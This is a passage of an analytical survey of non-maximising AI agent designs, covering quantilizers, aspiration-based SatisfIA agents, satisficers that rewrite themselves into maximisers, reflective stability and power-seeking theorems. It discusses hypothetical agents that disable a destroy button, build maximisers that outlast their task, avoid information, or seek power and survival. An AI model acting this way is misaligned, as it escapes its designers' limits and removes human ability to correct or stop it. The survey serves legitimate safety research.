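The expression in brackets is the average value of one ordinary attempt. So if ordinary attempts are worth making, quantilizing makes them 1/s times as valuable. If they do more harm than good, quantilizing can make them 1/s times as bad. For example, suppose an ordinary attempt has a 1% chance of success, and success is worth 1,000. If the average hidden cost is 2, an ordinary attempt is worth 8 and the 0.01-quantilizer is guaranteed at least 800. If the average hidden cost is 12, the attempt is worth −2 and the guarantee falls to −200.

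Quantilizing therefore suits tasks that people sometimes do well and rarely get disastrously wrong. It is much less suitable for tasks far beyond human ability, where *s* is tiny and even a small hidden harm can outweigh the benefit.

Taylor suggested that designers could sometimes make the rule more useful through "targeted impact". According to MIRI, this means specifying a restricted domain in which the agent has little impact, without requiring it to have little impact overall. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions how this could escape the trade-off between power and safety, since the agent seems to follow the same procedure as an ordinary quantilizer. The same procedure could still have a better guarantee if the designers correctly assumed that hidden costs arise only in the restricted domain.

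Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the agent makes many choices in a row, and when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. The second problem can arise even if people do no net harm on average. Suppose that every ordinary action has distant effects that the score leaves out, worth +1,000 for half of the actions and −1,000 for the other half, so that people who act normally break even. If the harmful half happens to rank higher on the score, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. The 1/q limit still holds, because the average harm is 500 under the base distribution and twice that for the quantilizer. But the limit applies only to harm, not to the loss of the benefits that offset it under the base distribution.

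## The case for hitting a target and not exceeding it

Satisficers and quantilizers both treat a higher score as at least as good as a lower one. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues that a powerful AI agent shouldn't have such a score. He leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that aim for a target and treat both overshooting and falling short as failures.

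The project calls such a target an aspiration. Simon used the word for a minimum, but here it also sets a maximum, because more isn't always better for quantities such as temperature or a patient's weight. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP.

A system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips can comply by making as many as possible. If the expected number has to equal 1,234,567, that plan fails, but the agent could still comply by following it with a tiny probability and doing nothing the rest of the time.

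### Passing a target from step to step

An agent that can choose at random can easily hit any achievable target on average. If its lowest possible expected total is L and its highest is H, it can get an expected total of E by following the maximising policy with probability (E − L)/(H − L) and the minimising policy otherwise. This would be disastrous in practice. For example, an agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

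The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, sets out an algorithm that can use more moderate actions:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still achieve from each state and after each action.
2. It gives every action its own target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action can achieve.
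3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
5. After acting, it sets a new target for the state it has reached. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

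The project's example is a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

| Action | Expected apples it can achieve | Target for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

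If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it picks the bus, it can take the bus every time, because the bus alone can meet the target. The bus can give an average of 2 to 4 apples, and the target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. On reaching the market, the robot therefore aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. It reaches the market two thirds of the time, so it again averages 2.5.

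The proof that this always works starts at the last step and goes backwards. Each new target lies within the range the agent can still achieve, and the random choice and the rescaling both preserve the average. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, that the number of states is finite, and that no state can recur.

An agent that subtracts what it has already gained from its target, instead of rescaling, can miss the target. Suppose a robot should collect 10 apples on average. A neighbour gives it either 15 apples or 1, with equal probability, and it can pick up to 9 more only if it got 1. If the robot subtracts, it picks 9 more after getting 1 and ends with 10. Its average is then 12.5, because nothing offsets the 5 extra apples it has when it gets 15. Under the rescaling rule, it picks only 4 more and ends with 5, so the average is exactly 10.

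A household that needs 10 apples would surely prefer the first robot. An agent that must hit an average exactly may have to do badly after bad luck, to offset how well it would have done with good luck. Such a target makes more sense for a recurring task, where the household can adjust each week's target to the number of apples it has left.

The project also lets an agent aim for a range. With a range of 10 to 12.5, the unlucky robot may pick anything from 4 to 9 apples. This robot is a satisficer with a threshold of 10, because 12.5 is the highest average it can achieve. Every satisficer is a special case of an agent that aims for a range, at least at the start of the task.

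### Several targets at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to any number of quantities. The aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. For example, it could be 10 pieces of fruit for at most €1 each, in any mix of apples and oranges. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

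With one quantity, the achievable totals form a range between the totals of two policies. With two quantities, they form a polygon that may have very many corners. The agent finds three policies whose results form a triangle that lies inside the polygon and overlaps the aspiration set, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole polygon. With *d* quantities, it needs *d* + 1 policies, whose results form a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle.

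In each state, the agent picks one candidate action by any method its designers choose. It also picks a candidate for each corner of the simplex, to pull the average outcome toward that corner if necessary. For each candidate, it moves a copy of the aspiration set, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits within what the candidate is known to be able to achieve. It then chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the average outcome within the original set and give the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. After acting, it fits the chosen action's set to the new state in the same way.

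An agent can start as a satisficer and become more moderate as its target range shrinks. Dima and colleagues point out that its later ranges may end below the highest total it could achieve.

The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set if some policy can achieve this, under the same assumptions as before. The time per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and only polynomially with the number of quantities, *d*. There is no proven limit on how long it takes to find the first policies, but in simulations with up to eight quantities, the search took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities.

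The guarantee still concerns averages. The fruit buyer could come home with 20 pieces half the time and nothing the other half. Designers can partly address this by using probabilities as the quantities. If a quantity is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, its expected total is the probability of success. An aspiration can then require at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of a particular accident. This limits risk directly, but only for accidents that the designers thought to describe and the agent's model predicts correctly.

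### Four actions and a target of 7

In the four-action example, where the scores are 4, 6, 8 and D's faulty 100, many mixes have an average score of exactly 7:

| Mix | Chance of taking D | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| B 50%, C 50% | 0 | 7 |
| A 25%, C 75% | 0 | 7 |
| B 98.94%, D 1.06% | 1.06% | −4.7 |
| A 96.875%, D 3.125% | 3.125% | −27.4 |

D has a hidden loss of 1,100, so any mix that hits the target has a true value of 7 − 1,100 × P(D). All these mixes meet the agent's target equally well. If the agent picks its lower candidate at random from A and B and its upper candidate at random from C and D, with equal probability in each case, its average true value is about −4.5.

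The target does limit the damage. No mix that averages 7 can include D more than 3.125% of the time, because D's score is so high that a larger share would push the average above 7. If D's score were a million, the limit would be about three in a million.

But this protection depends on the target being modest and the error in D's score being extreme. With a target above 8, every mix must include D, and with a target of 50 the agent must take D at least 46% of the time. If D's faulty score were 7, the agent could hit a target of 7 by always taking D. So the project's argument from Goodhart's law is weaker than it first appears. SatisfIA rejects satisficing because it leaves the agent with an imperfect score to pursue, even though an aspiration is also a target for a score that may be wrong. An aspiration removes the pressure towards extreme scores, but an action can still pass if an error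 brings its score to the target.

### Criteria for choosing among the mixes

Heitzig doesn't think it's enough to choose at random among the ways of hitting a target, because the unsafe ones may not be rare. The project therefore applies separate safety criteria to the many policies that can hit the target, so the agent can favour safer ones without giving up the guarantee of hitting it.

One simple criterion favours actions whose own targets are close to the current one, which tends to make the result less variable. The agent doesn't have to take the action that does best on the criterion. It can use a soft rule that makes an action with loss *g* less likely as the loss rises:

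P(a) ∝ exp(−β · g(a))

The number β determines how strict the rule is. In the four-action example, let the loss be the squared distance between an action's score and the target of 7, divided by the square of 96, the range of scores. C's loss is almost zero and D's is 0.94. At β = 1, the agent still picks D as its upper candidate 28% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so less than once in 10,000. But if D's faulty score were 7, the rule would favour D over every other action.

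Dima and colleagues suggest two other criteria. The first compares the agent's behaviour with a default policy, such as one learned from people, which plays much the same role as a quantilizer's base distribution. If we measure the difference as they propose and set β to 1, the agent in our single choice picks its candidates in proportion to their base probabilities. C is then the upper candidate 99 times as often as D, and the agent takes D about 0.02% of the time. The true value of its choices averages about 6.8, compared with 4.4 for the best quantilizer.

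That comparison makes the target look better than it should, because 7 is a good choice only for someone who knows that honest scores go up to 8. The agent also takes C about 63% of the time, more than six times as often as people do. If C did hidden harm, the agent would cause more than six times as much of it on average as people do, whereas a 0.5-quantilizer would at most double any hidden harm.

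Their second criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or set out to cause as much disorder as it could. An agent that prefers a low disordering potential tends to avoid situations where its failure could do a lot of damage. This can help even if the score is wrong, but the agent needs a good model of what could happen after each action.

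Such criteria are harder to design than they look. The project tried some on an agent that has seven days to end up with 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion was meant to prevent extremes by keeping the target near the middle of what the agent could still achieve. Under it, the agent harvested 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then stopped. A criterion that penalised large daily harvests made the agent do nothing for four days and then harvest 2, 6 and 6. Both criteria led to the extreme actions they were meant to avoid, because each covered only one step at a time.

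Dima and colleagues therefore advise against completely minimising any safety criterion or combination of criteria. Like a score, a list of criteria may leave something out, and an agent that pursues it too hard would recreate the problem of maximising a score.

A target can also be harmful in itself. One critic of the project pointed out that an agent told to make a few trillion paper clips, and no more, could still conflict with people who wanted to stop it. Heitzig agreed and replied that a system should refuse tasks that interfere with other people's goals. He presents aspirations as one ingredient of safety that may be necessary, not as a complete plan.

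### Learning to hit a target

The algorithms above start with a model of the world. In 2023, before the project adopted that approach, Heitzig supervised a two-month internship on training agents to hit targets by trial and error. The experiments adapted Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward after each action in each state, and DQN, a version that makes the estimates with a neural network.

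The agents faced three kinds of environment: a bandit problem with noisy payoffs and a fixed number of rounds, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty grid with an exit to find. The rewards were scaled so that a maximising agent would collect a total of 1.

In the first method, the agent aimed at every step for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, with no target for the total. In the bandit, the total reward rose linearly with λ, as theory predicts. In the boat race it seemed to rise with the square of λ, and the results in the empty grid were similar but noisier. This happens because λ affects both which states the agent reaches and what it does there. In one small example, the expected total is 20λ², so setting λ to one half yields 5 rather than 10. Designers therefore can't tell in advance which λ will produce the total they want.

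The second method passed a target from step to step and rescaled it, which required the agent to learn three sets of estimates together. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent tried to collect as much as possible and overshot every target. In the bandit, it later learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each run, and its average total gradually approached the target.

Simple subtraction, which has no guarantee, gave more stable results than rescaling. A maximiser only needs to know which action is best, so it can choose correctly even if all its estimates are far too low. An agent that rescales needs the actual values, and an error in any of them shifts its next target. An agent that subtracts can recover from some mistakes by collecting less later.

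A third method separately trained one policy with low rewards and one with high rewards, and used their estimates as the ends of the range. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both policies had settled but their estimates were still too low. With a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. The method did poorly on the empty grid, perhaps because the low-reward policy stayed in a corner while the high-reward policy headed for the exit, so neither learned much about the states the other visited. Nobody had tested that explanation when the internship ended.

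These results support the mathematics better than they support the method as a practical way to build agents. They also explain why Heitzig turned to planning with a known model, where the agent can calculate the ends of each range exactly. Dima and colleagues mention later, preliminary experiments that suggest learning can work for a single quantity.

### From targets to human power

Since adding an appendix to the project's series in July 2024, Heitzig has moved towards a different kind of goal. His new theme is human power, the subject of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop it in detail in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their agent tries to increase people's power, which they define as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can bring about any one of eight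 outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The measure gives the most weight to people with the least power.

In 2024 the project worked on the hypothesis that a powerful agent must not maximise any function of the state of the world. The new design departs considerably from this by counting more human power as better, although the agent pursues it only softly. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the agent is 2^β times as likely to take it, which is twice as likely at β = 1 and about a thousand times as likely at β = 10.

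Heitzig and Potham keep β finite for much the same reason that Heitzig adopted targets. The agent's model may be wrong, and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Full maximisation could push those aspects to undesirable levels. They also mention using the measure as a constraint, such as requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. That would be closer to an aspiration, but it may be impossible to satisfy, and they don't analyse it.

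The paper derives its predictions from small theoretical models and leaves experiments to a follow-up. In one model, a person relies on an agent's help and has two buttons, one that pauses the agent and one that destroys it. The agent usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press it too often or its help matters too much. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because it could never help again if it were destroyed.

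## Does a satisficer remain a satisficer?

A target or threshold constrains an agent only while the agent keeps using it. A capable agent may be able to rewrite its own code or build another agent to do the work. It can judge such a change by its expected utility, as it judges any other action. A maximiser seems to have no reason to adopt another rule, because the other rule would at best choose equally good actions. A satisficer can accept any change that meets its threshold.

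### The easy route to a threshold

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can modify itself has a very easy way to reach its goal, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument uses an inequality:

E[U | there is an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U | there is an agent that satisfices U]

A maximiser in a satisficer's place would achieve at least as much expected utility, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by becoming a maximiser. When the strategy is complicated and the change of code is simple, it is easier to become a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the details. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous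 as maximisers, unless their designers have ruled out every variant of this trick.

The inequality assumes that the two agents have the same abilities and utility function, and that nobody penalises an agent for being a maximiser. It also compares expected utilities as the agent calculates them. In the four-action example, a satisficer would expect a maximising successor to score 100, but the successor would take D and cause a loss of 1,000.

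Even with these premises, the inequality shows only that the switch is acceptable. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 that already expects 9.5 has no reason under its rule to become an agent that expects 12. The greater ease of switching matters only if the agent prefers easy routes, and the satisficing rule includes no such preference. When a reader raised this objection, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold, but remaining a satisficer might not.

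### Sally on the game show

A reader called BruceyB gave an example where remaining a satisficer does fall short. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally knows she will accept the 9 once she is on stage, because that meets her target.

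| Sally's rule on stage | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer that meets a target of 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximise | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Take the first offer that meets a target of 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, staying as she is gives Sally 8.5 and becoming a maximiser gives her 9, so she rewrites herself. The last row, which is not part of BruceyB's example, shows that she doesn't have to become a maximiser, since a satisficer with a higher target would do just as well.

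The example also works only if Sally's target before the toss is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a lower target she could stay as she is, and with a higher one no change would help. A satisficer that turned down the 9 paperclips with probability *r* would average 8.5 + *r*/2, so to meet a target of exactly 9 she has to be certain to refuse.

Sally's difficulty comes from applying her target to each decision separately. If she chose a plan for the whole show in advance and kept to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to change her code. The rescaling rule for aspirations has the same effect. Before the toss she can average between 8.5 and 9, so her target is at the top of the range. After a win the range is 9 to 10, and the rule raises her target to 10.

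Armstrong welcomed the example and added that a satisficer that plans in this way would often behave like a maximiser anyway. Sally does so here only because just one plan meets the target. If losing the toss yielded 9 paperclips, accepting the first offer would average 9 and refusing it would average 9.5. Both plans would meet the target, so Sally could choose the one with the lower average. Armstrong also made a point that is harder to answer, which is that an agent with limited computing power may be unable to work out every plan in advance and may turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution.

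Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong tried to design such an agent and found that it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its expected utility can't fall if no new information arrives.

### Why a cap doesn't make an agent stop

Several readers thought that Armstrong had set up the problem badly, and that a satisficer's utility should simply stop rising at the target. There are two ways to write this down:

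min(E[paperclips], 9)  and  E[min(paperclips, 9)]

The first expression, Armstrong's satisficer, caps the average. The second caps the value of each outcome before taking the average. Suppose an action has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise produces none. It yields 10 paperclips on average, so it meets the first agent's target of 9. The second agent values this gamble at almost nothing and makes 9 paperclips instead. Sally would also have no reason to rewrite herself if she capped each outcome at 9, because prizes of 9 and 10 would be worth the same to her and she would average 8.5 either way.

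But the second agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. Arbital gives the example of an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds no utility, but the system still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car above a plan with a probability of 0.999. Raising the probability again, to 0.99999, adds only 0.00009 to expected utility, but a maximiser takes any gain that doesn't require giving up something it values. If more energy always gives a slightly higher probability, the best plan uses all the energy the system can get. Armstrong similarly describes an agent with capped utility that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

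A utility penalty for effort would make the agent stop. If each round of checking cuts the chance of failure by 90% and carries a penalty of 0.001 units, the agent stops after three rounds, because the fourth would gain only 0.0009. This works only if the penalty covers everything the agent might use up. A deadline also helps, since nothing the agent does afterward can make the car pink in time, but it doesn't restrain the agent before then.

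Arbital then considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This agent doesn't need more certainty and may paint one car and stop. But any plan, however extreme, that has a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets the threshold, and so does building a maximiser to do the painting.

### Acceptable actions that nobody chose between

In 2015 Armstrong revised his view. He now thought the real problem was that satisficers' behaviour is undefined, not that they want to become maximisers. The rule doesn't define a minimum, though we imagine a satisficer doing the minimum required to reach its goal.

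His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. Several courses of action meet this threshold. The agent could press the button and do nothing else. It could become a maximiser, which would press the button too. It could start maximising something unrelated, since for almost any quantity, either an agent that wants more of it or an agent that wants less of it will press the button. Or it could send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button.

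This version of the argument is stronger than the one from 2011 because it doesn't need a satisficer to have any motive for switching. It also calls for a different remedy, since a ban on self-modification would exclude only a few of the dangerous options. An agent that can't edit its own code might still build a separate maximiser that carries on after the task is finished. The designers have to specify how the agent chooses among acceptable actions, and Armstrong concluded that they must deliberately build in any modesty they want.

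Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, points out that a satisficing traveller whose limit for a hotel room is $150 doesn't discriminate between rooms at $149, $100 and $1. A satisficer can also give up expected utility it could easily have. Arbital's *Other-izing* gives the example of a threshold of 0.95 and a policy with an expected utility of 0.98. The agent may mix in a policy with zero expected utility, and with these numbers it can do so about 3% of the time and still meet the threshold.

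Adding more thresholds would narrow the choice. One reader suggested that an agent with many things to satisfice would be safer, because maximising one of them could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that the thresholds can be merged into one. If the agent needs at least N₁ of one good and N₂ of another, it can satisfice

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

which is the smaller of the two surpluses. A maximiser of this quantity would then be an acceptable successor. Merging makes the test stricter, since a coin toss between 10 of one good and 10 of the other gives an average of 5 of each but always leaves one of them at zero. But the reply is enough to show that a longer list of goals doesn't by itself exclude maximisers.

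### Consistency and stability

An agent's way of deciding is reflectively consistent if the agent approves of building another agent that decides in the same way, and reflectively stable if it approves *only* of such successors. In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the satisficer as an example of an agent that is consistent but not stable. It approves of another satisficer, but it may also approve of a maximiser, because it expects the maximiser's results to meet the threshold.

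An agent can be stable in this sense without being safe. For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips will try to build only other agents that care about paperclips. The problem can also arise without a threshold. Arbital describes a meliorizer, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It too can approve of a copy of itself, but building a maximiser may offer higher expected utility.

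*Closest stable alternative preferences* calls the maximiser's own stability almost a theorem, with many caveats. For instance, nobody else can care how the agent works inside, and limits on its computing power must not affect its motivation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning that they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in. The proofs assume that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value. A maximiser that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

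The same step works for a satisficer that chooses whole policies. If a self-modifying policy meets the threshold, so does its unmodified twin, so the agent never needs to change its code to meet the threshold. That confirms the reply about Sally's planning, but it is not very reassuring, because the unmodified twin of a policy that creates a maximiser also behaves like a maximiser. Demski and colleagues find their own result unsatisfying for a different reason. No real agent can choose its whole policy in one calculation, and their proof for an agent that decides step by step also assumes that the agent's decisions are well coordinated with one another, which Sally's are not before she rewrites herself.

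Agents that almost maximise can drift a long way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled agents that can choose their own future policies, and found that a perfect maximiser loses nothing by having this power if it judges the consequences by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the model to an agent that accepts any choice within ε of the best. This is a satisficer whose threshold sits just below the highest achievable value. If γ is the discount factor and each step yields between 0 and 1, the expected loss of future value from step *t* onwards can be as large as

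min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

up to a small constant factor. The loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the agent can collect at most 10. It could act optimally for 44 steps and then hand over to a successor that never earns anything. At the start, the rewards after step 44 are worth at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the plan is within 0.1 of the best and the agent may accept it. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step would never lose more than 0.1 from the value still ahead of it. If γ is 0.99, the handover can happen after 688 steps.

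These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change it likes and that no human steps in to correct it. But their result shows a wider risk, that an agent with some slack may become almost anything, not only a maximiser, as Armstrong's argument about undefined behaviour suggests.

Perfect maximisers with slightly wrong information do better in this model. If the agent's utility function is off by at most ε per step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 10 in the example and doesn't grow with time. This doesn't justify maximising a faulty score, because the result requires the error to be small in every situation, and D's score in the four-action example is wrong by 1,100.

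### Agents that aim for an interval

Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes agents that maximise f(E[U]), where *f* neither always rises nor always falls. A satisficer also maximises f(E[U]), but its *f* jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and stays there. Since this *f* never falls, a satisficer can accept whatever a maximiser would choose. If *f* is instead 1 only when expected utility lies between 4 and 6, a maximiser's choices may well push expected utility above 6.

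In his example, three actions yield 0, 5 and 10. One will be removed at random, and the agent must then choose between the other two. A policy fixes in advance which action the agent takes from each pair, so there are eight possible policies. A maximiser always takes the larger number and averages 25/3, or about 8.3. Only two policies average between 4 and 6, and both average exactly 5. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Both sets of preferences are circular, so neither ranks the actions consistently, and no utility function over the actions could produce them. Choosing at random also averages 5.

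This agent has no reason to become a maximiser, but it isn't stable. Suppose the actions yield 0, 4 and 11 instead. If chance removes the action worth 11, the agent can't raise its expected utility above 4. Before the draw, however, it can commit to a circular policy that averages 5, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent with inconsistent preferences. Armstrong told one reader that the design is highly unstable and usually turns into something else very quickly.

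Such an agent can also meet its target by managing what it knows. Suppose it wants its belief in some claim to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would show whether the claim is true. If its belief is already 0.5, it does best not to watch. If its belief is 0.3, it could ask an unreliable witness to watch and give a vague account. Its belief might then have a 20% chance of rising to 0.5 and an 80% chance of falling to 0.25, which keeps the expected value at 0.3.

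*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* extends the idea to sets of acceptable values with a gap in the middle. If anything from 0 to 2 or from 8 to 10 is acceptable, a policy worth 1 and a policy worth 9 both pass, but a coin toss between them is worth 5 on average and fails. An agent may then prefer not to learn something that would lead it to mix the two.

Like SatisfIA's targets, an interval doesn't exclude extreme plans. If the acceptable range is 0.8 to 1, a ruthless plan with a 90% chance of achieving a utility of 1 falls within it. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent can also make an extreme plan deliberately inefficient so that it falls within the range.

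### Would a quantilizer build a maximiser?

Arbital describes the quantilizer as a step towards a stable design, because a quantilizer isn't "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximiser or to build a stronger optimiser. This argument has some merit, because the quantilizer's 1/q limit applies to building a maximiser as it does to any other action, while a satisficer has no such limit. People also can't edit their own source code, so that action has zero probability in a distribution taken directly from human behaviour, and a quantilizer using that distribution never takes it.

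But the protection comes entirely from the base distribution, and the quantilizer's rule doesn't favour successors like itself. Suppose people would build a quantilizer in 1% of cases and a maximiser in another 1%, and that building the maximiser scores highest of all actions and building the quantilizer second highest. With q = 0.02, the agent builds each of them half the time. With q = 0.01, it always builds the maximiser. The agent is therefore not reflectively stable by Yudkowsky's definition, and if people never build quantilizers, it isn't even reflectively consistent.

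Building optimisers is also fairly ordinary, since programmers often write code that searches through options and keeps the best one. Arbital notes that in many steps of a calculation, taking the top-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one. A quantilizer that imitates programmers may therefore often write code that optimises. So Arbital's claim holds for actions that people rarely take, but not for common ones that score well.

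Arbital treats the search for a better rule as an open problem. The rule should suit agents with limited computing power. An agent that follows it should approve of successors that follow it too, and preferably of no others. The rule should also count the optimising done by anything the agent builds, so that a mild agent could build an equally mild successor but not a maximiser. That requires a definition of an optimiser, because even a thermostat pushes the temperature around it towards a set value, and a rule that forbade building such devices would rule out much useful work.

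## Do non-maximising rules still favour gaining power?

An agent can be dangerous without rewriting its code or building a maximiser. It might stop people from switching it off, or collect money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for maximisers, showing that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the tendency doesn't depend on maximising, even though a satisficer might seem to have less use for power because it doesn't need the best outcome. In these results, power means roughly the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes, which an agent loses if it is destroyed.

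### Swapping the utilities

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as their example. Suppose the game has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. The agent has a utility for each outcome. The *orbit* of a utility function is the set of functions made by assigning its utilities to the outcomes in every possible order. With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members.

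A decision rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if, whenever it favours A, we can make it favour B instead just by permuting the utilities. A maximiser that prefers death will choose the cherry if we swap the utilities of death and the cherry. A rule that chooses death whatever the utilities are isn't retargetable.

The theorem also needs a definition of "most". Let p(B | u) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in B when its utility function is *u*. B is favoured for most settings, by a factor of *n*, if every orbit satisfies

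(number of *u* with p(B | u) > p(A | u)) ≥ n × (number of *u* with p(A | u) > p(B | u))

Ties count for neither side.

The proof is a counting argument. If a utility function in the orbit makes the agent favour death, swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives a function that makes it favour survival, and so does swapping it with the apple's. As long as different swaps never produce the same function, at least twice as many functions favour survival as favour death. With *n* such swaps, the ratio is at least *n* to 1. So if gaining power opens up 999 outcomes for every one available without it, and the theorem's conditions hold, at least 99.9% of each orbit either favours power or is tied.

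### Three outcomes in six orders

Suppose a satisficer has a threshold of 3 and picks with equal probability among the outcomes that pass. With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, two outcomes always pass.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
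| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The maximiser survives in four orders and dies in two. The satisficer is certain to survive in two orders and has an even chance in the other four, so it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli summarise this example by saying that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival under every rule they compare. That is wrong for the satisficer, which strictly favours survival in only two of the six, but the theorem still holds because it only requires at least twice as many orders to favour survival as favour death, and none favour death.

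Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two thirds of the time. Changing the satisficer's threshold doesn't affect this average, provided that at least one outcome passes:

| Threshold | Orders favouring survival | Ties | Orders favouring death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The average stays the same because these agents choose outcomes only by their utility. Over a whole orbit, each outcome has each utility equally often, so the agent chooses each outcome equally often. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the average is two thirds. An agent that minimises utility, or picks an outcome at random, has the same average.

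The result also depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable outcomes. With a threshold of 3, it dies in four of the six orders if it considers death first and accepts it whenever it meets the threshold. If it considers the two fruits first, it survives in all six. Armstrong pointed out that the satisficing rule leaves this choice open.

### What the theorem assumes about each rule

In the general version, the agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes. The larger set B must contain *n* copies of the smaller set A, each made by swapping pairs of outcomes. These swaps must leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. If Pac-Man could reach each fruit only 90% of the time, this condition would fail, because swapping death with the cherry would create a guaranteed cherry, which isn't one of the agent's options. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 would still aim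 for a fruit exactly as often as before, so a failure of this condition doesn't always change the conclusion.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | With equal probability among options whose expected utility reaches the threshold | Any threshold; if nothing passes, every option counts as having probability zero |
| Boltzmann choice | With probability proportional to exp(expected utility / T) | Any T above zero |
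| Best-of-N | Draws N options and keeps the best | Every option is equally likely in each draw |
| Quantilizing | Samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution | The base distribution gives every option the same probability |

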